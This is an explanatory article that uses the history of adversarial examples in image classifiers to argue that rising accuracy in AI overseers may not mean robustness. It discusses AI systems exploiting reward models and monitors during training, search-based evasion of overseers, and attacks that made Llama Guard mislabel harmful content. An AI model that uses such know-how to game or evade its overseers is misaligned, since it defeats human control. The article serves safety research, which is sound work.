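# Adversarial Examples as a Precedent: Why Accuracy on Ordinary Inputs May Not Predict Robust AI Oversight

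## What the comparison claims and the terms it uses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known ones are photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice, which an image classifier (a program that labels pictures, for example as "dog" or "bus") then labels incorrectly. Adversarial examples for deep neural networks became a research subject in 2013. In the years that followed, image classifiers grew far more accurate on ordinary photographs, but these attacks kept working. Some AI safety researchers take that history as a warning about AI models that check the work of other AI models. Such a checker might get better at catching ordinary mistakes without getting better at catching a model that picks its outputs to get past the check.

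### A photograph and its altered copy

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labelled correctly. They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make AlexNet give that label. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". To the eye, each altered photograph looks the same as the original. The average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store.

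The direction of the change matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to handwritten digits, making it roughly sixteen times as large as their adversarial changes. The digits became hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%, compared with zero on the adversarial copies. To explain how a network can do so well on test pictures and so badly on adversarial ones, they tentatively suggested that fooling inputs are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet one lies close to nearly every picture in the set. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) was harsher, arguing that even classifiers with excellent test results had not learned the concepts behind the labels.

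Two numbers keep these things apart. Benign accuracy, which many papers call clean accuracy, is the share of ordinary inputs, ones that no attacker chose, that a system judges correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still judges correctly after an attacker has altered them within stated limits. Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for its true label and D for a measure of distance between inputs. Then

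- benign accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y;
- robust accuracy is the probability that f(x′) = y for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make, for example 8/255 of the full range for each pixel value. The unaltered picture is one of the permitted x′, so robust accuracy cannot exceed benign accuracy, but the definitions allow it to be zero even when benign accuracy is close to 100%. Nobody can try every x′, so researchers usually run particular attacks and report the accuracy that remains, which a better attack may lower. They also report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. A classifier with 90% benign accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has a measured robust accuracy of 45%.

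These figures mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, know and try. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defender cannot count on keeping the design secret. They also ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested, and regard results against non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, points out that success rates from different threat models are not comparable.

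The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to give correct outputs for them. Attacks differ from natural distribution shift, which is a change in the inputs that nobody made to fool the model, such as a switch to photographs from a new source.

### From classifiers to overseers

In AI oversight, the overseer is the system that judges outputs or actions, and the overseen model is the system that produces them. The overseer might be a language model that reviews code, a monitor that reads an AI agent's actions, or a reward model that scores outputs to train another model. Research on scalable oversight studies how to supervise AI systems reliably when their capabilities may exceed the evaluator's (*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, 2026). The evidence is mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks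 from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Two further terms complete the vocabulary. An oversight scaling trend is the way the overseer's success changes as the overseer, the overseen model or both become more capable. A strategic AI is one that chooses its outputs partly for their effect on the overseer's verdict. With these, the argument runs as follows:

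1. Oversight results often improve with capability.
2. Researchers obtained most of those results with overseen models that were not trying to pass.
3. Image classifiers also improved on ordinary inputs, for years, without becoming robust.
4. An improving trend is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about how an overseer would do against a strategic AI.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about a body of experiments, so one can check them study by study. In one line of work, a strong model trained on a weaker model's judgements can outperform that supervisor. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a paper on deception in negotiations between language models, asks whether the stronger models behind this encouraging result are exploiting the limits of their supervisors, which one cannot tell from a good average score.

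Step 3 has long been documented. Carlini and colleagues called robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", since an attacker could often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to the level of random guessing. Six years later, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's report on terminology, still expressed much the same view. It described machine-learning systems as vulnerable despite significant progress, and cited stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed limit signs.

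Step 4 is a modest inference by analogy. It concerns only how much rising benign accuracy should reassure us, and leaves open whether oversight will fail or whether more capable overseers are worse. The inference would be much weaker if benign and robust accuracy rose together in overseers, or if some affordable kind of training closed the gap between them.

People who think about AI risk have disagreed about that last possibility for years. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples and alignment, describes a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early writers on the subject. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard training method, to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, meaning special inputs on which it fails. He did not expect more computing power to remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly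 altered picture correctly takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

The essay tentatively favors Christiano's view. Its main evidence is an experiment in which Guy Gaziv and colleagues attacked adversarially trained image classifiers. The pixel changes that fooled those classifiers also changed what people reported seeing, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The classifiers' remaining weaknesses therefore seem to be partly shared with humans. This is encouraging for image classification, but the training relied on knowing in advance what an attacker might do (make small changes to pixels). It is much less clear how to list the corresponding possibilities for a language model's outputs.

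### Why an average says little about a search

Suppose an overseer misses a share p of bad outputs. A bad output that turns up by accident gets through with probability p. Now suppose that an attacker can prepare N bad candidates, test each of them against the overseer and see which ones pass. If the candidates pass or fail independently of one another, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one passes with probability

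1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1% and N = 500, this comes to 99.3%. For an overseer ten times as good, with p = 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 500 candidates succeeds is 39%, but with 5,000 candidates it is again 99.3%. On a benchmark of ordinary mistakes, the second overseer would catch 99.9% of them, which sounds nearly perfect. Against an attacker who searches for failures, the same improvement means the attacker needs ten times as many candidates for the same chance of success. Whether that is enough depends on how much effort each attempt takes.

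The same formula applies to testing. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the tester will almost certainly see none. An attacker with a better method than random sampling may still find one.

The calculation assumes that the overseer's misses are independent across candidates and that the attacker gets feedback. Independence can fail in the defender's favour. If an overseer lets everything through on one task in a hundred and catches every bad output on the other ninety-nine, its average miss rate is still 1%, but 500 candidates for the same task have no better chance than one. Independence can also fail in the attacker's favour, because real attackers seldom draw at random. Szegedy and colleagues used the network's error to choose which pixels to change, and so reached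 inputs that random noise would practically never have hit.

Without feedback on which candidates pass, an attacker gains nothing from having 500 of them. About five would pass, but the attacker does not know which, so a single submission still has a 1% chance of passing. Limits on the number of attempts, or a penalty for the first attempt caught, also weaken the search.

Training often supplies plenty of feedback. When a reward model scores thousands of outputs and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, the algorithm is searching against the reward model, even if the model being trained has no plan to deceive. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues more generally that a judge that is right on nearly all natural inputs is still unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones.

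### The FAR.AI argument

The best-known version of this worry for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, appears in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave, co-founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Most plans for aligning an advanced AI use helper systems to train or check the main system, which acts in the world. The essay argues that all contemporary machine-learning systems are exploitable by default, and its evidence includes a superhuman Go program that lost to a specially trained opponent. If the helpers are exploitable too, the main system may learn to exploit them during training instead of becoming aligned.

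Gleave argues that how likely the main system is to exploit the helper depends on ability and incentive. Ability covers the computing power available for finding an exploit and how much the main system knows about the helper, from a rough idea of its design to full access to its code. The incentive is strongest when training directly optimises the helper's verdict. Gleave rates five families of methods on both and calls the ratings subjective.

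| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning, in which the main system copies demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification, in which an imitator consults copies of itself and training builds a stronger model from the result | High | Low | Medium |
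| Auditing tools, which test or inspect the main system without training it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because a developer who has paid for an expensive training run will probably not scrap the model after one failed audit. The developer will adjust the training and try again. Each round is another chance to produce a model that passes without being aligned, so N in the calculation above goes up. According to the essay, overseers that supply a training signal do have one advantage, which is that they usually keep learning during training. People can therefore correct an exploited overseer, provided that they notice the exploit in time and are not fooled themselves.

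Gleave also estimated when the robustness problem might be solved. The essay counts it as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar, because it could be met even if attackers could permanently trick an AI into giving them 10% more resources in a trade. Gleave put a 20% chance on this happening before transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did), 45% on it happening afterwards and 35% on it never happening. The 45% is based on the money and automated research that powerful AI would bring to the problem, and the 35% on the possibility that attacks keep improving alongside defences. The last two cases add up to an 80% chance that developers would have to align the first transformative systems using helpers that those systems could exploit.

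These are judgements from March 2023, and the essay acknowledges that they rest on little evidence. Most research on adversarial examples concerned settings very unlike alignment. An overseer may need to avoid only catastrophic mistakes, which is easier than avoiding all mistakes. Greater capability also often brings some robustness. The essay therefore called for scaling laws for robustness, to compare with the known ones for capability. The comparison would show whether the gap between robustness and capability widens or closes as models grow.

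Gleave and others at FAR.AI then looked for such laws in language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. In his October 2024 talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave called the balance between attack and defence "still very offense dominated" and thought it changed little with model size.

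Gleave had spent much of a decade's work on robustness arguing that attackers had the upper hand, but by 2026 had changed position on one problem. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave judged that defenders could win when trying to stop language models from giving long, detailed help with harmful requests. Developers can combine several kinds of safeguard, and an attacker must keep the model going along with a harmful purpose for thousands of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) without any monitor noticing, rather than just flip one label. This reasoning concerns people who misuse a model from outside. Gleave did not apply it to a main system that exploits the helper training it, and gave no new probabilities, so the 20%, 45% and 35% remain judgements from 2023.

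## ImageNet classifiers, 2012 to 2018: accuracy rose and attacks kept working

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and until 2017 an annual competition on it was a main measure of progress in image classification. Top-1 accuracy, the share of test photographs for which a classifier's first choice is the right label, rose from 56.9% for AlexNet in 2012 to 82.7% for NASNet in 2017. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested whether classifiers had also become harder to fool in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* Strong attacks still succeeded almost every time, and the more accurate models tended to be fooled with smaller changes to the image.

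### Eighteen models and four attacks

Su and colleagues compared 18 models from seven families of architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers and connections). The least accurate, at 41.5%, was a very small MobileNet, a design for phones. The attacks on every model used the same 1,000 randomly selected photographs, except those the model already misclassified. The attacker had full access to the network. In the main comparison the attacks were targeted, so an attack succeeded only if the network output a particular wrong label, picked at random, which is harder than causing any error at all.

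All four attacks use the gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel to move the network towards the wrong label. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the same amount. Its iterative version takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the picture closest to the original, in Euclidean distance, that gets the wrong label. EAD-L1 adds a penalty on the total size of the pixel changes.

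The one-step method had a targeted success rate below 3% on every model. Ten steps of the iterative version achieved a very high success rate on all 18. The Carlini-Wagner and EAD-L1 attacks came close to 100% on almost all of them. By this measure, models did not become better protected in the five years between AlexNet and NASNet.

Success rates near 100% cannot rank the models, so Su and colleagues also measured distortion, the size of the change that a successful attack needed. They used a binary search over the attack's settings to find the smallest change that worked. For the iterative attack, with distortion defined as the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, they fitted this line:

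distortion = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(1 − accuracy)

Halving the error rate therefore lowers the distortion by about 0.02, or 5/255. They fitted the line to six of the 18 models. The last column below gives the line's value at each model's accuracy.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Top-1 accuracy | Distortion on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 56.9% | 9.6/255 |
| VGG 19 | 2014 | 144 million | 71.1% | 6.6/255 |
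| VGG 16 | 2014 | 138 million | 71.5% | 6.5/255 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 2016 | 61 million | 77.8% | 4.7/255 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 2016 | 56 million | 80.4% | 3.8/255 |
| NASNet | 2017 | 89 million | 82.7% | 2.8/255 |

The Euclidean distance in the Carlini-Wagner attack showed the same trend. So did CLEVER, a score that estimates, without running any attack, a lower bound on the change needed to fool a classifier. The trend is therefore probably not a quirk of one attack algorithm.

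### How firm the trend is

Su and colleagues concluded that classifiers had sacrificed robustness for accuracy. The evidence is stronger that robustness did not improve, since attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

One reason is the choice of the six models, which lie on a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model in the test was both more accurate and more robust. Selecting models this way guarantees that robustness falls as accuracy rises. The result is still informative, because the frontier would have been a single point if the most accurate model had also been the most robust. But a line through the frontier describes the best robustness available at each level of accuracy, and is a poor guide to a typical model. The line also cannot continue for long, because it reaches zero robustness at an accuracy of about 88%, where a classifier would have to fail on unaltered pictures that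 it classifies correctly.

Architecture affected robustness more than size did. AlexNet, ResNet-v2-152 and Inception-ResNet-v2 all have roughly 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), yet AlexNet's value on the line is at least twice that of the other two. Accuracy alone does not determine how easy a model is to fool either. MobileNet-0.50-160 was only slightly more accurate than AlexNet, at 59.1%, but was more vulnerable on every measure. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were mostly more accurate and also slightly more robust in terms of the largest pixel change, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness appears between families rather than within them.

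Su and colleagues also tested two objections. The first is that accurate models may look fragile because they classify some difficult photographs correctly, and these may be easy to push into the wrong class. The trend remained when the comparison used only the 327 photographs that all 18 models classified correctly. The second is that the attacks may only swap similar labels, such as two breeds of dog, an error that matters little and becomes easier as models learn finer distinctions. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks using the label to which the network gave the lowest probability as the target, and the attacks still succeeded nearly every time. In a check on one of the networks, 96.6% of these labels were unrelated to the true one in a standard hierarchy of English nouns.

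They also tested transfer, meaning whether pictures made to fool one network also fool another. Across all 306 ordered pairs of models, adversarial examples made on the two VGG networks transferred well to the rest, while most others worked mainly within their own model family. An attacker without access to a model can therefore sometimes prepare the attack on a different one, but in 2018 success depended heavily on which model the attacker used.

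### Why tiny changes add up

The best-known explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it needs only arithmetic. Suppose that a classifier computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker may change each input by at most e. The best choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by e and to lower every input that has a negative weight by e. Each change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

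e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If the average size of a weight is m, this shift equals e × m × n. The limit e applies to each input separately, so it doesn't depend on the number of inputs, n, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and e is 1/255, the smallest step an image file can store, the aligned change shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, so the typical shift is only 0.01 / 255 × √150,528, or about 0.015. The aligned change is 388 times as effective, which is the square root of the number of inputs. Random noise would have to be larger than the entire brightness range to match it.

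A change of 5.9 may be large or small, depending on the scale of the score. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds for "dog" against "cat", a classifier that assigns "dog" a probability of 95% has a score of 2.9. The aligned change, which moves no pixel by more than one step, lowers the score to about −3.0, and the classifier now assigns "cat" a probability of 95%.

Real networks are not linear, but many of their components are nearly so, because designers choose components that are easy to train. The fast gradient sign method tests this idea by treating the network as linear around a given picture, with the gradient in the role of the weights. One step of size 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, label a panda a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and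 99% on altered ones, so the vulnerability does not require depth. The digits needed much larger changes, 0.25 of the brightness range, which fits the formula, since each picture has only 784 inputs.

The same arithmetic explains why training on random noise helps so little. Noise hardly moves the score, so training on it changes the network very little. In the experiments on digits, networks trained on random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples, about as many as a network without such training.

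The results of Su and colleagues show a limit of the linear account. Larger single steps made the targeted attack less successful, and the attacker had to recompute the direction along the way. If networks were close to linear over the whole distance, one large step should have been enough to reach a chosen label.

The formula also gives a reason for caution about their trend. The 18 models took pictures of different sizes, and with more inputs, a smaller change per pixel has the same effect, other things being equal. If the more accurate models took larger pictures, as was common at the time, input size explains part of the decline in distortion. Su and colleagues tried to adjust the Euclidean measure for size by dividing the distance by the number of pixels. This overcorrects, because for a given change per pixel the distance grows only with the square root of that number, so a model with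 larger pictures would look more fragile than it is.

### Cues that people cannot see

The linear account does not explain why training gives weight to thousands of faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these patterns help predict the label. Photographs of cats, for example, differ from photographs of dogs in ways that people do not notice but a network can use to tell them apart. The paper calls such a pattern a non-robust feature if a small change to the picture can reverse it. Training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage a network from using such features.

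Their main evidence is an experiment with relabelled pictures, which goes as follows:

1. Take a photograph of a dog and alter it slightly, so that an ordinary network labels it "cat".
2. Give the altered photograph the label "cat".
3. Do the same throughout the training set, with other pairs of labels. To a person, the labels now look wrong.
4. Train a new network on this set alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

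The new network did well on the ordinary test set. It cannot have learned what a cat looks like to a person, since the training pictures labeled "cat" looked like other things. In one version of the experiment, all pictures from the same true category received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible shapes would have done badly on the test. The alterations must have carried information about real cats. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the robust features in the training pictures. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a network with some resistance to attack.

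This account helps explain the history of ImageNet. If faint, reversible cues help a classifier get ordinary photographs right, then using them better raises benign accuracy without improving robust accuracy. It also explains transfer, because different networks can learn the same cues from the same data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* supports this by showing that the architectures that learned most from pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50 were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. However, the patchy transfer that Su and colleagues found suggests that families of networks share only some of their cues.

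Some adversarial examples may have nothing to do with useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots that come from the particular weights of one trained network. The relabelling experiment shows that alterations often carry real features, but not that they always do.

### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, agrees with it 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each mostly noise with a slight lean towards the label. With 10,000 weak features that lean by 0.03 each (against noise with a standard deviation of 1), the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time.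 An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 barely changes the strong feature but reverses all the leans, so the sign of the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this task a classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures. More data does not help, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy is part of the task itself.

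Photographs may or may not be like this. People reliably recognise objects in slightly altered pictures, which suggests that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore the brittle cues.

### What would tell the accounts apart

The three accounts are compatible because they address different questions, though they lead to different predictions. The linear account explains how small changes add up, the second explains why networks respond to faint patterns, and the third addresses whether a classifier could do without those patterns.

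The relabelling experiment counts against high dimension as the full explanation. If high dimension explained everything, the relabelled pictures should have taught the new network nothing about ordinary photographs, because a direction that happens to change one network's score need not mean anything. Adversarial examples that are merely bugs would teach a new network nothing, so repeating the relabelling with different kinds of attack could show which ones produce pictures that teach it something.

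In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict between accuracy and robustness should persist however much data one has. If the conflict came only from a shortage of data or computing power, it should shrink as both grow. In their experiments on three image datasets, training against attacks reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures in all three when there were many training examples, but improved it on at least the simplest dataset when there were few. These results favour a real conflict, though the models and datasets were small by today's standards.

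*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) still finds no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples. It proposes superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a small push on several of them can mimic another. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, the paper showed only that training against attacks reduced superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to the work of Ilyas and colleagues. Networks trained against attacks drop their non-robust features, so they have fewer features to represent. On synthetic data, where it was known which features were non-robust, the networks dropped exactly those.

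### Attacks on vision-language models, 2025 and 2026

Many open vision-language models, which describe pictures and answer questions about them, process pictures with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked a version of CLIP that labels 76.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. With full access to the network, and changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range, they reduced its accuracy to 0% on ImageNet and on each of the 14 other image datasets they tried.

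Models built on CLIP are also vulnerable. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, scored 71.5% on a standard set of questions about pictures and 0.3% under attack. Its captioning score fell from 121.7 to 4.4. Wang and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA produce six exact messages, including advice to sell one's stocks, and succeeded on every picture they tried. These results are for undefended models, and versions trained against attacks resisted them far better.

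A weaker attack makes the same kind of model look much more robust. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, tested LLaVA on questions from the same dataset, and its accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 76.8%, even with a budget of 16/255. The model version and the scoring differed somewhat, but the main reason is probably that the attack took few steps (five at the smallest budget), while Wang and colleagues started with attacks that need little compute and then used more intensive ones on the pictures where those had failed. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision lost at most 10.4 points at budgets up to 16/255, but this is hard to interpret because it started from 42.8%, far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, probably because of the set-up.

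The evidence is mixed on whether newer or larger models resist attacks better. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an attack prepared on an older open model succeeded about 69% of the time against two small GPT-4.1 models, but only 33% of the time against the smaller of two small GPT-5 models and 47% against the larger. Among open models, the same attack succeeded 65% of the time on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 67% on the 7-billion version. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) also reports large differences between models, with success rates from about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to more than 45% on Granite-Vision. Size does seem to help against alterations that were not optimised against the particular model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that a tenfold increase in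 model size lowered the success rate of such alterations by about 13 points.

Commercial models are harder targets, because the attacker cannot see their internals. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, altered 100 pictures so that a model would describe a different, chosen picture instead. They prepared the alterations on open models, using answers from the target model only as a guide. The success rates depended strongly on the budget:

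| Budget | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

Without any queries to the target, the success rates at 16/255 were still 93%, 81% and 64%. Human judges of these outputs gave rates only one or two points lower. However, the definition of success is lenient, because it requires a similarity of only 0.3 between the model's descriptions of the altered picture and of the chosen one. With a threshold of 0.7, the rates in the bottom row of the table fall to 45%, 40% and 11%, so many of the altered pictures led to descriptions that only partly matched the chosen picture.

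Claude's results varied greatly between attacks. With the same budget, an earlier attack succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 but only 9% of the time on Claude. Anyone who had tested with that attack alone would have considered Claude robust. The new attack succeeded 70% of the time on the same Claude model.

Attacks of this kind also work on a model used to check other models. Llama Guard 3 Vision is Meta's classifier for harmful content in conversations that include pictures. According to Fox and colleagues, attacks with a budget of 8/255 in Meta's own tests raised the share of harmful content that the classifier mislabeled from 21% to 70%.

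## New photographs and ordinary corruptions: where accuracy did predict performance

A classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was a good guide to its accuracy on new photographs, as long as nobody had picked them to fool it. Researchers could often predict a model's score on a new test set to within a point or two. ImageNet accuracy also predicted, though less exactly, how well models would do on blurred or noisy pictures. The years of progress on ImageNet were therefore real, even though adversarial attacks kept working.

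### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet test pictures for almost a decade, and some of the gains might have been specific to those pictures. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 photographs (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and paying online workers to follow the original labelling instructions.

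Models typically scored 10 to 14 points lower on the new pictures. Their ranking hardly changed, though, and the new scores lay close to a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point of accuracy that later models gained on the old test pictures came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. If the models had improved mainly by adapting to the old pictures, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably just slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, they recovered the original scores almost exactly.

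### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They fitted lines to the 78 standard models, which were trained on the usual data without special measures for robustness. They first converted each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The r-squared (the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for) was 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet, a collection of objects in varied scenes. It was 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames.

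Such a close relationship makes it hard to say which models are robust. Suppose that model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a new one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B does better on the new pictures, but it loses 14 points and A loses only 5. Taori and colleagues use this example to motivate a measure that they call effective robustness:

effective robustness = acc₂ − b(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is the accuracy on the new test, and b(acc₁) is the new-test accuracy that the fitted line predicts for a standard model with the same acc₁. The example has no fitted line, so we can use the one for ImageNetV2 as an illustration. It predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B, so A's effective robustness is +6.4 points and B's is −3.7 points.

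A model can get a high value without being any better. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses moves it above the line. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 82.9% on the old pictures and 72.2% on the new ones. Using its answers for 42% of the pictures and guessing on the rest would lower those scores to about 35% and 30%. By comparison, a real model that scored 35.1% on the old pictures got only 24.1% on the new ones. Taori and colleagues therefore also check relative robustness, which is how much a technique raises acc₂ compared with the same model without it.

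Judged this way, most techniques for making classifiers robust did little for new photographs. The main exception was training on far more data, but its gains were small and inconsistent. One model trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 the line predicted. Another model trained on the same images did slightly worse than the line predicted.

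### Corruptions and attacks on the same models

The testbed also included pictures altered by corruptions and by attacks. The corruptions, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and JPEG compression, were each applied at five strengths. The attacks used gradients to find very small changes, limited to 2/255 per pixel value or a similarly small Euclidean distance. The table combines the corruption and attack results of Taori and colleagues with the ImageNetV2 scores from Recht and colleagues.

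| Model | Ordinary pictures | New photographs (ImageNetV2) | Corruptions, average | Small-budget attacks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 24.1% |
| VGG 19 (with batch normalisation) | 74.2% | 61.9% | 37.9% | 16.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 49.4% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 47.8% | 22.5% |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 61.7% | 37.0% |

AlexNet kept 38% of its ordinary accuracy on corrupted pictures, and NASNet kept 75%. Under attack, AlexNet kept 43% and NASNet 45%, while the three models in between kept less than either. So over five years of progress, the share of accuracy that models kept roughly doubled on corrupted pictures but barely changed under attack.

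Accuracy on ordinary pictures also predicted accuracy under attack much less closely than it predicted accuracy on corrupted pictures. Standard models that scored 82% to 84% on ordinary pictures scored 57% to 63% on corrupted ones and 23% to 37% under attack. The attack figures overstate the models' robustness because they average over four weak attacks, and the stronger gradient attacks described in the previous section succeeded almost every time.

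When researchers trained models directly on corrupted images, performance on corruptions was a poor predictor of performance on new photographs. A model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost only 1% of accuracy on such pictures, compared with 12% for a baseline model. On video frames, it lost 18% and the baseline lost 19%. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

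### How widely the line holds

Miller and colleagues trained about 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations to find out whether such lines exist outside ImageNet. Many methods much older than modern deep learning, such as nearest neighbours and random forests, followed the same lines as neural networks. More training data or longer training moved a model along the line but not off it. The table gives r-squared for some of their comparisons, computed on a scale similar to the logarithmic one above.

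| Training data | New test data | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) | A new collection built the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test pictures with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst-scoring region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife camera pictures | Cameras in new places | 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.54 for others |
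| CIFAR-10 | The same test pictures with random noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue samples, some with tumours | Samples from a new hospital | 0.40 |

The last two rows show that the linear relationship can break down even without an attacker. Models that were right about 95% of the tissue samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from the new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and training on pictures with varied colours raised r-squared to 0.77. In the noise test, r-squared rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs.

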